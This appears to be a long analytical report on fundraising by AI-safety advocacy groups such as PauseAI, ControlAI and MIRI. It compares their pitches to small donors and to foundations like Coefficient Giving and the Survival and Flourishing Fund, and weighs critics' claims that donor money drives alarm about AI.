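PauseAI US's detailed pitch to forum readers raised $100,000 from 12 gifts, according to the group's Manifund ledger. One gift was for $90,000, and the other 11 averaged about $900. Nine supporters of its separate Every.org drive for lobbying software gave an average of about $700. Apart from the one large gift, the detailed pitch raised only slightly more per gift than the simple public request for software.

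The $90,000 came from Greg Colbourn, who gave one bitcoin. Colbourn wrote that a global halt to AI development was "pretty much the only way" humanity would survive the next five to ten years. He also said Elmore and her group had impressed him. His view of the danger was much more extreme than anything in the pitch, and Elmore told forum readers she was less pessimistic than he was. The pitch's success thus depended on a donor who was already alarmed. It didn't have to frighten him, though he may have needed the budgets and plans that filled it before giving such a large sum.

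### ControlAI

ControlAI describes the same threat to everyone. In a summary of its results, ControlAI (2026) says that its mission is to avert the extinction risks posed by superintelligence and that it informs lawmakers "without mincing words". It asks the public to contact their representatives, and by January 2026 people had sent more than 160,000 messages through its website.

ControlAI wrote its most detailed pitch, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, for people who could give far more than small donors. It also begins with extinction, from artificial superintelligence (ASI). Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that vague dislike of AI is useless and sometimes harmful, because only people who understand that their survival is at stake will accept the economic and military sacrifices a ban would require. ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend time on job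 losses or autonomous weapons.

The plan also details how ControlAI would spend the money. With $50 million a year, it would hire about 18 people to brief members of Congress and could meet every member within three to six months. About six more people would approach state lawmakers. ControlAI would spend $16 million on advertising, enough for roughly two billion views in the United States, and try to increase its supporters from 180,000 to two million within a year. As evidence that the plan is feasible, Miotti and colleagues report that about one employee had briefed 18 members of Congress in five months.

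They also estimate a 10 percent chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30 percent with $500 million. Taken literally, the first $50 million would add 10 percentage points and the next $450 million another 20, so each early dollar would raise the chance of a ban about four and a half times as much as each later one. But they say in a footnote that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling. The estimates also depend on several difficult conditions, such as AI becoming one of the top ten political issues in the United States and in two or three other major countries.

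When ControlAI posted the plan on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, one reader thought the odds were far too high and asked for a record of past forecasts that would justify trusting them. Another worried that warning governments would lead them to race for a powerful new weapon, much as earlier warnings had led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. These readers doubted that ControlAI could do what it proposed, or that doing it would help, but neither objected that the plan was too frightening.

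ControlAI's supporters have tried to provide more evidence. lgonza (2026) and a co-author compared its lobbying of British politicians with eight other campaigns and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient recent campaigns. ControlAI started with no political contacts, and about three staff persuaded 125 lawmakers to sign its statement in 16 months. The statement mentions extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but not for a ban on superintelligence.

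The figures are less clear-cut than that ranking suggests. ControlAI gained about eight signatures a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, gained about seven, all from members of the House of Commons. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories sit in the Commons, and the rest are in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law gained about ten a month and won the law, though it had a much larger staff and asked for less. ControlAI's record looks best after adjusting for how unfamiliar its subject was, but that adjustment can't be made exactly.

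Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose. They conclude that giving to ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for people who take extinction from AI seriously. Their comparison measures only how quickly politicians signed a statement, so it can't show how much the money reduces the risk. They also assume that the donor already believes in the threat.

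ControlAI invites foundations, major donors and individuals considering gifts of at least $100,000 to get in touch, and says it is not set up to receive smaller gifts. Its warnings to the public therefore don't directly bring in small donations. They may still help it raise money from wealthy donors, because Miotti and colleagues present the public's response, such as messages to senators about extinction, as evidence that the method works.

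ControlAI could also use its mailing list to test whether alarm raises money, though it would first have to start accepting small gifts. By May 2026 the list had more than 200,000 subscribers, enough to send two versions of an appeal to 100,000 people each.

### PauseAI and PauseAI UK

PauseAI used less alarm with small donors than with better-informed readers, the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict. In December 2025, it asked for €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026. It called the appeal "PauseAI's Little Helpers" and illustrated it with volunteers in Santa hats. The text describes what a stipend makes possible, such as leading a local chapter instead of sending a few emails, but doesn't give reasons for pausing AI.

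The appeal used several techniques that charity research supports. It introduced individual volunteers by name in daily videos and explained exactly what each €175 would do. It also offered a matching gift, a technique with weaker support. A copy of the donation page from January 18, 2026 shows that PauseAI had received €10,607.84 from 46 donations, an average of about €230.

The appeal may have reached its target, although the page showed only about half that amount. Donors had promised to match gifts until the total reached €21,000. If the €10,607.84 on the page left out the match, the match would have been enough to bring the total to €21,000. The page may also have missed some large gifts, because PauseAI asked people giving €1,000 or more to consider a bank transfer.

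PauseAI's other public pages are similarly calm in tone. Its standing donation page lists expenses and achievements. An older roadmap describes whom PauseAI would hire with €200,000, €600,000 or more than €1.2 million, but not what might happen if it failed.

The threat is much more prominent in a long pitch that PauseAI posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong in mid-2026. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, Da Rui and Fournes (2026) describe a mass movement as "likely decisive to humanity's survival past the next few years". They argue that politicians who privately accept the danger won't act until enough voters demand it. A member of the European Parliament told them she agreed but needed more public support.

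PauseAI Global, the name PauseAI uses to distinguish itself from PauseAI US, also expected skeptical readers. It answers four objections, including that a mass movement could turn against AI in general and do more harm than good. It also lists ways its plan could fail, with warning signs for each. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and $1 million to grow as planned, and described what it could do with $3.5 million. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement in under two years.

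The responses on LessWrong were again about whether PauseAI would make a difference. One reader liked the strategy but hadn't donated, mainly because PauseAI doesn't work in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. Another would not donate while PauseAI shared a name with PauseAI US, and accused Elmore of personally attacking other people in AI safety. A third read Elmore's posts, liked many of them and considered donating to PauseAI US. Donors can evidently object to a group's hostility toward people without objecting to its warnings about AI.

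One reader, a potential donor, wanted more alarm. They had attended PauseAI's London protest and noticed that the speaker never mentioned extinction. They had also seen little mention of it in campaigns aimed at members of Parliament, and thought leaving it out was a mistake. This is only one person's opinion, but it shows how a donor who evaluates charities carefully can prefer a more frightening message, since someone who gives to prevent extinction has reason to worry if the charity talks about something else.

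PauseAI has practical reasons to talk about AI problems other than extinction. A director of its Australian chapter estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" began with employment and then introduced the larger danger.

PauseAI UK describes a similar approach in its own request for funds. It says it uses positive images and a more measured tone than most campaign groups, and it expects many people to care more about lost jobs or autonomous weapons than extinction. But it told forum readers that public pressure "might be the only way that humanity avoids extinction". In reply to a reader's question, it put its chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20 percent with its current money and staff. At the time, it had about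 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of organizing work a month.

### How far small gifts go

Small donors helped start the American AI protest movement. Before PauseAI US existed, gifts of about $400 to $10,000 let Elmore leave her job. They came from members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity. A few gifts of this size can support one organizer but not a staff of three.

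PauseAI US expected to spend about $290,000 in a year. The 11 smaller gifts on Manifund would have covered less than two weeks of that spending, and Colbourn's gift would have covered nearly four months. According to the *PauseAI* page on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles facts about AI organizations, the group's total revenue in 2024 was $288,319. That figure doesn't separate small gifts from grants, so it doesn't show how much came from small donors.

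PauseAI's income is easier to divide between small donors and larger funders, though only roughly. Longterm Wiki puts donations to PauseAI at about €715,000 through December 2025, of which FLI reportedly gave €422,961, or 59 percent. Small donors could have given at most the other €292,000, and some of that probably came in large gifts. Colbourn, for instance, intended to give PauseAI about as much as he had given PauseAI US. PauseAI says it has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, which is lower than Longterm Wiki's figure, perhaps because it counts spending and not money received.

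PauseAI needs $300,000 a year to survive. Its stipend appeal drew 46 donations averaging about €230, and at that average it would need more than 1,000 donations a year. In mid-2026 its money was due to run out in October, but a single large donation then extended this by about two months. Two months at the survival budget would cost around $50,000, and the 46 stipend donors had given about a quarter of that.

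The French chapter may be an exception. PauseAI calls it self-sustaining, with more than 100 paying members and its own employees. But 100 members would each have to pay €300 a year to cover one €30,000 salary, so the chapter probably has other income.

PauseAI UK is an example of how much small gifts can raise in an emergency. The group needed about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI, which had been covering all of its costs, could do so only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI UK raised roughly £5,000 soon after its first request. It later reported in a pitch on Manifund that individuals had given about £13,000 in two months, more than three-quarters of its costs for that period. People may not keep giving at that rate once the emergency is over, and one or two donors may have given much of the money.

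PauseAI UK doesn't expect to rely on many small donations. In a post about anonymous donations, it wrote that it had few potential donors and that much of the available money came on condition that the donor not be named publicly. It suggested that a donor might, for example, work for an AI company and fear retaliation. A protest group can therefore depend on a few anonymous donors even when it has broad public support.

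### Asking individuals without alarm

PauseAI's stipend appeal shows that a campaign group can raise at least a modest sum without describing a threat. PauseAI US took a similar approach when it asked for $10,000 for lobbying software. It explained how the software would make calling a representative easier, and mentioned "AI danger" only at the end. Both groups were probably writing to people who already knew the reasons for a pause.

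Research groups can ask for much larger sums in the same way. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sought $3.9 million for research on how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. Of this, $2.4 million would cover its basic plan until June 2027. Forethought based the request on its budget and on hiring at least three researchers. In 2026, the basic plan would cost $4.1 million and pay for about 13 full-time staff, while a larger plan would cost $5.1 million and pay for 16. Donors can see what the extra money would buy, but they have to judge whether more research is worth it. The request shows that a group can ask individuals for millions with little alarm, but it does not show that doing so raises more than a frightening appeal would.

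### Whether the threat changes with the audience

The table sets the three pairs of pitches side by side.

| Pitch | Opening claim | Threat | How support would help | Evidence offered | Sum asked | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US, public page | It may soon be too late to pause AI | Superhuman AI that nobody can control | Public pressure makes strict laws possible | Little in the appeal; counts of meetings and calls in the profile | None | No total shown |
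| PauseAI US, forum pitch | The group's money is running out | "AI danger", not described | The same | Budget, program and staff backgrounds | $150,000 | $100,000 from 12 gifts |
| ControlAI, summary of results | It works to prevent extinction | Extinction | Informed lawmakers and voters bring about a ban | Counts of briefings, supporters and messages | None from small donors | 160,000 messages to lawmakers |
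| Miotti and colleagues, plan | It works to prevent extinction | Extinction | The same | The same, plus costs, milestones and odds | $50 million a year | Not reported |
| PauseAI, stipend appeal | Volunteers are the heart of the movement | None | Stipends give volunteers more time | Named volunteers | €21,000 | €10,608 from 46 donations, perhaps before matching |
| PauseAI Global, forum pitch | AI safety needs a social movement | Extinction, perhaps within years | Organized voters give politicians a reason to act | Track record, budgets and answers to objections | $300,000 to $3.5 million a year | One gift worth two months of costs |

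In all three pairs, the pitch to better-informed readers gives more detail about costs and plans, but the threat it describes does not change consistently. The threat stays the same for ControlAI, is somewhat weaker for PauseAI US and is much stronger for PauseAI. Three groups are too few to establish a general rule, but there is little sign here that organizations reserve alarm for small donors.

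The forum audience may explain part of PauseAI's pattern. Many forum readers already take extinction seriously, so a writer can mention it without persuading them that it is plausible. Their familiarity with the idea could also explain why PauseAI US hardly mentioned it. The size of the request matters too. Someone asked for $1 million will want to see a budget whatever their view of the danger, while few people would read a list of possible failures before giving €20 toward a stipend.

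These pitches show what organizations expected to work, which may differ from what does. The results can't show whether those expectations were right, because one donor gave 90 percent of the money in the PauseAI US forum drive, and ControlAI doesn't ask small donors for money.

The forum pitches also aren't formal grant applications, which usually stay private. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) is a public summary of a $200,000 grant to Elmore's group. It describes support for "responsible AI development" and for the message that nobody should build powerful AI before knowing how to keep it safe. It doesn't mention extinction, but the wording may be the institute's rather than Elmore's.

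## What foundations and very large donors fund

Funders publish instructions for applicants that describe what evaluators look for, so readers can tell whether an applicant could gain anything by making the danger sound worse.

### What Coefficient Giving looks for

The most detailed instructions are in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which Coefficient suggested should take no more than an hour. Those who passed this stage usually spent another two to six hours on a full proposal. If the proposal also looked promising, a member of staff investigated the project, discussed the plan with the applicant and settled a budget.

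At the first stage, Coefficient's staff concentrated on the applicant's theory of change, its record of managing similar projects, and its strategic judgment. The theory of change had to explain how the applicant's activities would make a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe. Later, staff examined the budget and asked whether the applicant had recognized how the project might fail or do harm. Coefficient usually preferred to give a new grantee between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and then consider a larger grant if the work went well.

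These published criteria do not include the applicant's own estimate of the risk. An applicant who put the chance of extinction at 90 percent would not score higher for it than one who put it at 5 percent. Coefficient had already accepted that the danger was serious. It began its call for proposals by warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years, and it excluded work that had no major bearing on such a catastrophe. Applicants therefore had to address a catastrophic risk, but they did not have to use fear to convince Coefficient that the risk was real.

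Alarm could still affect how staff rated an applicant's strategic judgment. Coefficient looks for "reasoning transparency", which means showing what a conclusion rests on and how confident the applicant is in it. An evaluator might mark down an applicant who declared extinction certain without explaining why. The evaluator might also mark down one who avoided mentioning the worst outcomes, because Coefficient wants applicants to be "scope sensitive", or to give more weight to bigger problems. ControlAI admits that its estimate of the odds of winning a ban comes mostly from gut feeling. This is transparent, but it also shows an evaluator how little supports the estimate.

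For campaign groups, the choice of subjects was probably a bigger obstacle than the criteria. Coefficient listed six subjects, including policy proposals, law, international governance and technical tools for enforcing rules. Public campaigning was not on the list, though Coefficient was willing to consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. It also discouraged applications to start organizations with several broad aims, and set a higher standard for unrestricted grants than for specific projects. A young protest group that needs money for salaries, events and lobbying would fit these rules poorly even if it wrote in a calm tone.

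Coefficient's staff usually seek out grantees, so they often have an opinion of a group before they read its proposal. After this call closed, Coefficient moved more staff time from reviewing applications to looking for gaps in the field.

### How SFF's evaluators divide the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) process gives more influence to individual enthusiasm. An applicant to its 2026 round had to be a charity, a company in an eligible country or a project sponsored by a charity. It also normally needed an early grant from a "Speculator", a trusted person chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. SFF reports that over 95 percent of the applications its evaluators assessed in past rounds had received one of these grants. This figure leaves out applicants who never reached the evaluators, so it is not a success rate.

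Evaluators must at least skim every qualifying application, then estimate how much good each additional dollar would do. A group's first $100,000 might save it from closing, while the next $100,000 might only let it rent a better office. The funder similarly estimates the value of trusting each evaluator with the money. Software combines these estimates to produce a set of grants, which the funder can adjust.

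The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the S-Process generally favors projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable. As a simplified example, suppose three evaluators control $1 million each and rate the value of giving to each applicant from 0 to 10. One rates a protest group 10 and the others rate it 0, while all three rate a research laboratory 5. A committee that went by average ratings would fund the laboratory first, because it averages 5 and the protest group averages 3.3. But if the evaluators can spend their shares separately, the one who rated the protest group 10 can still fund it.

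A few enthusiastic evaluators can be enough for an applicant to do well at SFF, so an alarming group that divides opinion can succeed there, just as an unpopular message can succeed with small donors. The outcome also depends on the evaluators, who change from round to round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it gives no feedback to those it doesn't recommend, so a rejected group couldn't tell whether its tone affected the decision.

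SFF is also a natural place for campaigners to apply because Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, off-switches and committees that can veto projects. SFF sometimes uses alarming language itself. When it announced a 2026 round on human enhancement, it warned that AI could entirely replace the human species. The word "extinction" in an application is unlikely to shock an evaluator working for such a funder.

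Alarm is less useful to applicants when a fund wants a particular piece of research. The AI Safety Fund (AISF 2024) invited proposals for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Its criteria for impact included whether the research would improve tests of agents' safety and whether people could use the results in practice. A researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction would not help a proposal meet either criterion. The fund also told applicants that it would not reject them for criticizing its funders.

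### Whom the funders chose

The table lists some of the decisions that bear most directly on whether institutions avoid alarming groups.

| Recipient | Main work | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data and research, without advocacy | Coefficient Giving, October 2026 | $22.7 million |
| Epoch AI | The same | SFF, 2026 | $646,000 |
| PauseAI Global | Protests and organizing | SFF, 2026 | $1,497,000 |
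| PauseAI US | Protests, organizing and lobbying | FLI, 2026 | $200,000 |
| MIRI | Public campaigning and policy | SFF, 2024 | $54,000 |
| MIRI | The same | SFF, 2025 | $1,607,000, as a match |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress | SFF, 2024 | $288,000 |

Epoch AI received smaller grants for several years before its big one. Its *Funders* lists a first grant from Coefficient Giving of $1.96 million in June 2022 and eight more since, for a total of $47.8 million. This fits Coefficient's stated preference for starting with up to $2 million a year and giving more after it sees results.

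Epoch does not lobby and takes no position on whether progress in AI is good or bad. A calm tone is part of that role, because governments and companies that disagree about AI are more likely to trust figures from a neutral source. It is not clear whether Coefficient would have paid less for the same measurements in a report that dwelt on extinction.

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave PauseAI Global more than twice as much as it gave Epoch, despite PauseAI Global's highly alarming public pitch that year. SFF lists $1,017,000 for PauseAI Global from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. The total is about five times what the group needed to survive for a year, and more than 100 times what its stipend appeal had raised from small donors.

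SFF's evaluators consider what an additional dollar would achieve, and Epoch already had tens of millions of dollars from Coefficient, so the comparison doesn't show that the evaluators preferred PauseAI Global's protests to Epoch's data. PauseAI Global's application may also have been calmer than its public pitch. But the evaluators must have known what kind of group it was, and its warnings did not stop them from recommending one of the larger grants in the round.

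MIRI's grants from SFF rose about thirtyfold between 2024 and 2025. A change in message can't explain most of the increase, because MIRI had already turned to public alarm before the 2024 round ended. Between rounds, the evaluators changed and MIRI's plans developed. MIRI also took its entire 2025 award as matching funds. SFF's software favored applicants who accepted matching, because it counted the value of the outside donations they would have to raise.

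MIRI's support in 2025 came from a few people. SFF had divided its evaluators into three panels. The three people on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of power, were responsible for $1,561,000 of the award, while the six on the Main Track recommended $46,000. SFF also simulated an evaluator with the average of everyone's opinions and $3.6 million to distribute. It assigned $676,000 to FAR AI, a research organization, and nothing to MIRI.

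Two of the six Main Track evaluators were Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. In an earlier round, evaluators with a conflict of interest could answer questions about a group but could not fund it. If the same rule applied in 2025, a third of the panel could not support MIRI, which may partly explain the panel's low figure.

SFF let grantees choose their own matching terms. MIRI picked the one-for-one rate and the December 31 deadline that its fundraiser relied on, while several other groups chose deadlines as late as the following September.

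FLI's $200,000 for PauseAI US would cover about 70 percent of the $290,000 the group had expected to spend in a year. FLI has also reportedly supplied more than half of the donations to PauseAI. FLI itself campaigns about AI and already agrees with much of what these groups say, so its grants can't show how a more detached foundation would respond.

SFF supports some alarming groups, but its list for 2024 to 2026 includes no grant to PauseAI US or ControlAI. ControlAI may never have applied. PauseAI US had received several early grants from SFF's Speculators, but the evaluators, a different set of people at SFF, turned it down in 2024.

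SFF and FLI, the institutions most open to alarm, are also small funders. In its mid-2026 table, Manifund expected Coefficient to give about $1 billion to AI safety that year and SFF about $30 million. The amounts in the table add up to roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. FLI isn't in the table, but it gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025. If it gave a similar amount in 2026, SFF and FLI together would provide about 3 percent of the money. A group that can raise grants only from these two can still get institutional funding, but it is competing for a small part of the total.

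### PauseAI US and Open Philanthropy

In a forum comment, Elmore attributed PauseAI US's lack of support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to politics, accusing the funder of giving her the runaround because it wanted Anthropic to win. Her complaint did not extend to foundations in general, and she named SFF and FLI among the group's supporters.

Other forum users have suspected a less deliberate bias. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. One user thought the people in charge were sincere, but that institutions tend to hire people who share their outlook. Another, who had worked in AI policy advocacy, doubted that profit played a role. This user thought some influential people in the field expected AI companies to behave responsibly, and so considered it too early to lobby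 for rules the companies opposed.

Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, yet in 2026 they together provided about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which wants to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful AI. This counts against the simplest version of the financial explanation, because it suggests that owning part of an AI company doesn't prevent someone from funding its opponents. It doesn't rule out a bias among Open Philanthropy's staff two years earlier.

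There are also more ordinary explanations. PauseAI US was small in 2024 and had a short record, and Coefficient, Open Philanthropy's successor, puts a lot of weight on track record. Size alone is less likely to have ruled out PauseAI US, because its budget of nearly $300,000 a year was within the range Coefficient later described as normal for a first grant, though at the low end.

Lobbying also creates legal problems. An American charity may lose its eligibility for tax-deductible gifts if it spends too much on lobbying or on grants to lobbying groups. Many foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts for setting aside money for charity) cannot give to 501(c)(4) organizations. A foundation's lawyers might therefore object to a grant that its program staff want to make.

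Foundation staff could also doubt that protest works, or worry that it makes the whole field look extreme. The role of alarm is hardest to isolate in this explanation, because someone embarrassed by a protest outside an AI company's office may be reacting to the slogan about extinction, to the protest itself or to both. It isn't clear from Elmore's comment which of these reasons, if any, persuaded Open Philanthropy.

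### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress and did not organize protests, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It wanted a law requiring licenses and independent audits for the most powerful AI systems. In two years its staff met with congressional staff more than 400 times, held eight briefings, endorsed about a dozen bills, and drafted more modest proposals on subjects such as cybersecurity and whistleblower protection.

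If a group with such conventional methods can't find funding, advocacy may put funders off more than alarm does. But the Center's case doesn't clearly separate the two, because its message was less moderate than its methods. According to one former employee, it spoke openly about catastrophic risk when other advocates preferred subjects that lawmakers found easier to accept, so a funder who disliked alarm would have had some reason to turn it down.

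Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbies in Washington, but it works on present harms as well as possible catastrophes. By 2025 it was the only group of this kind for which Open Philanthropy had publicly listed a grant. This is perhaps the best evidence that a broader and less alarming message helps a group win grants from a large foundation. But the group also had a larger team and more policymaking experience, and Open Philanthropy might have preferred it for those reasons alone.

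The Center's internal problems are another possible explanation. It hired quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them, and had too little technical expertise. Two members of the founding team also left early. Several people familiar with the funders told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. The former employee still believed that funders held advocates to too high a standard, but came to give more weight to the Center's own mistakes.

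Funders had two concerns about advocacy itself. They feared that it could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that would be hard to repeal, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only money. They also worried that weak advocates would use up the little time lawmakers have for AI. Both concerns would apply to a calm but incompetent lobbyist as much as to an alarming one.

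The results of lobbying are also hard to document. The Center could cite three cases in which congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills, and offices that quoted its endorsements, but it could not show how many of its 400 meetings would eventually matter. Research groups have an advantage when funders ask about track record because they can send their publications.

The former employee estimated that between 1 and 15 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy. Another person who knew the field gave a best guess of 2.5 percent. These estimates are rough, and a low share doesn't prove that funders are prejudiced against advocacy, because the share also depends on how many competent groups apply. But it does mean that an advocacy group has unusually few likely funders, even before anyone considers its tone.

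SFF was again the exception. It supported the Center for AI Policy in 2024, and in 2025 it recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and $516,000 for Encode, all of which try to influence AI policy. The Center for AI Policy failed while at least one institution was funding similar work on a larger scale.

### Gifts from very large donors

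MIRI's most recent income came mostly from two very large donors. Between December 2025 and early 2026, it raised about $16.3 million from its fundraiser and the two gifts that followed. The two donors provided 79 percent of this, small donors 11 percent, and SFF 10 percent.

The first came from an anonymous donor who contacted MIRI in January and, by MIRI's account, offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal. By MIRI's count at the time, the fundraiser was about $2.8 million short. The donor seems to have chosen the amount to fill the gap, and might have given less if small donors had given more. If so, some of the money raised by a more effective public appeal would have replaced part of the anonymous donor's gift instead of adding to MIRI's income.

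This donor had presumably followed the appeal, since the offer mentioned its target. But the appeal included a budget and a shortfall as well as a warning, and someone who wants to close a funding gap may be responding to those figures rather than to the warning.

Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterward. MIRI would need five or six fundraisers like the one in December 2025 to raise as much from small donors. MIRI doesn't explain why he gave it. He had been funding work on AI risk through Open Philanthropy for about ten years. Alarm may still have been a reason for this gift, but his long involvement makes it difficult to credit the book, the appeal or any other single message.

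Moskovitz has a close relationship with Coefficient Giving, but the two don't make the same decisions. He and Tuna started a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011, and its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's staff investigate projects and recommend grants, many of which Good Ventures pays for. They also recommend projects to more than 20 other philanthropists. MIRI thanked Moskovitz personally for his gift and did not mention Coefficient or Good Ventures. The gift therefore shows that he was willing to support MIRI, but not that Coefficient's evaluators thought highly of it.

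Moskovitz has also begun to rely on evaluators outside Coefficient. He joined SFF's main round in 2026 and was among the first to finance Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses SFF's method but plans four rounds a year. He may have wanted to support groups that Coefficient was badly placed to fund, or to hear from people with different opinions. In either case, his money could go to groups that make alarming appeals even if alarm had not persuaded him.

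The rest of his money in SFF's round gives little sign that he favors alarm. Seven groups, not including PauseAI Global, received $1 million or more of it. The largest amount, $3 million, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and $1.2 million went to a foundation that studies how to extend human life. The evaluators shaped these choices, so the grants are only a rough guide to his own preferences.

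Buterin's gift to FLI dates from 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the public campaigns about extinction, so it can't have been a response to the appeals of recent years. But it still helps pay for such campaigns through FLI's reserves. Some of the $200,000 that PauseAI US received in 2026 may therefore come from Buterin's gift, which he made before PauseAI US existed.

### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

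Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which should make it easier for its founders and employees to turn their holdings into donations. The co-founders' pledge to give away most of their equity doesn't commit them to funding AI safety, and nobody outside the company can confidently predict how much the field will receive or when.

How wealthy donors give may matter as much as what they think of alarm. Some may choose recipients themselves, as Moskovitz did with MIRI. Others may hire advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, which plans their donations and compares possible grants. Manifund estimates that Longview would direct about $350 million in 2026, up from $60 million the year before. Advisers are likely to ask about track record and theory of change, much as Coefficient does, even though the money comes from individuals.

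Donors who put their shares into donor-advised funds would also face legal limits. Many of these funds can't give to a 501(c)(4), so groups such as ControlAI's American arm could be unable to receive this money, whatever the donors thought of their warnings.

Recipients may also have reservations. FLI refuses donations from AI companies, but this may or may not cover a gift from a founder's personal fortune. PauseAI and MIRI would have to decide whether to accept money that comes from a business they want to restrain, and the donors would have to decide whether to offer it. The earlier gifts from Tallinn and Moskovitz show that an investor in Anthropic can be willing to offer such money, but they are a poor guide to what the people who built the company will do.

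A single gift of $18 million would be ten times what MIRI's small donors gave in December 2025. A few decisions by Anthropic's shareholders could therefore affect a campaign group's income far more than any rewording of its public appeals.

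## Whether donations push organizations toward alarm

Donors can influence what an organization says. If frightening appeals bring in money, an organization that depends on donations has a reason to keep making them, even if the danger hasn't grown. Critics often accuse AI safety groups of doing this. But income and alarm can be correlated for at least four reasons, most of which don't require anyone to be dishonest.

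Appeals may sound alarming because an organization's leaders believe the danger from AI is severe, or because they have found that alarming wording brings in more donations. Donors may also choose groups that already share their view, or groups whose message raises too little money may close, leaving only those whose message raises enough. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but each would leave different evidence.

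| Why income and alarm go together | Timing | Private statements | After a loss of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders believe the warning | The message changes when leaders change their minds | Match the public warning | The group keeps its message and spends less |
| Leaders sharpen the wording because it pays | The message changes when money is short or a test shows what works | Often milder than the public warning | The group tries a different message |
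| Donors pick groups that share their view | The message comes first and the money follows | Match the public warning | The group keeps its message and looks for like-minded donors |
| Groups whose message doesn't pay close | No group changes its message, but the mix of groups changes | Match the public warning | The group closes |

A sincere writer can make an appeal more alarming without lying, by choosing the more frightening of two accurate sentences about extinction because it raised more money last year. But the organizations that close aren't always the less alarming ones. The Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophic risk and ran out of money in 2025, while a rival with a broader message won a grant from Open Philanthropy.

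### The accusation of profiting from fear

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by wealthy effective altruists. As evidence of what he called "propaganda money", he noted that 83 percent of people in a Chinese poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much AI safety groups spend in each.

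Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who traces the field's money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin. In her Techdirt article *2023*, she said that effective altruist organizations had spent half a billion dollars on the field. By 2025 she put the figure at more than $1 billion, and she argued that the money had created "a top down" movement with no grassroots.

In a later report, which Moynihan covered in the New York Post, the Bull Moose Project put the donor network's spending at $5.9 billion. That is more than twice Manifund's rough totals for 2025 and 2026 combined, so it may include grants for other causes. In the same article, Nathan Leamer accused the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" of ignoring the consequences, mainly that America would fall behind in the AI race. Leamer runs Build American AI, which campaigns for rules the AI industry prefers.

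These critics mostly accuse large donors of paying for alarm, rather than accusing charities of frightening small donors into giving. If the critics are right, some institutions fund groups because those groups are alarming, which would contradict the idea that alarm deters institutions.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng accuses some organizations of something closer to sharpening their wording. He writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. A large British study had found that warnings of extinction mostly failed, and Ng expected many messages about war and the environment instead.

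Some groups have broadened their message in this way, but MIRI and ControlAI still lead with extinction, even though that message ranked last in published tests. Groups that only wanted to please the public would have dropped it. MIRI and ControlAI could still be pleasing donors, because a message that most people reject may appeal strongly to the few who give large sums.

A person can also be both sincere and calculating. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that spread around the world. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" but argues that an organized group with a practiced media strategy helped publicize the warning.

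### How the groups and their defenders reply

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it valued AI's benefits and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on its risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that billionaires talk about. If so, the donors' money can't have created most of the public's distrust. Adelstein added that the fact that some rich people believe in a risk doesn't make it less serious.

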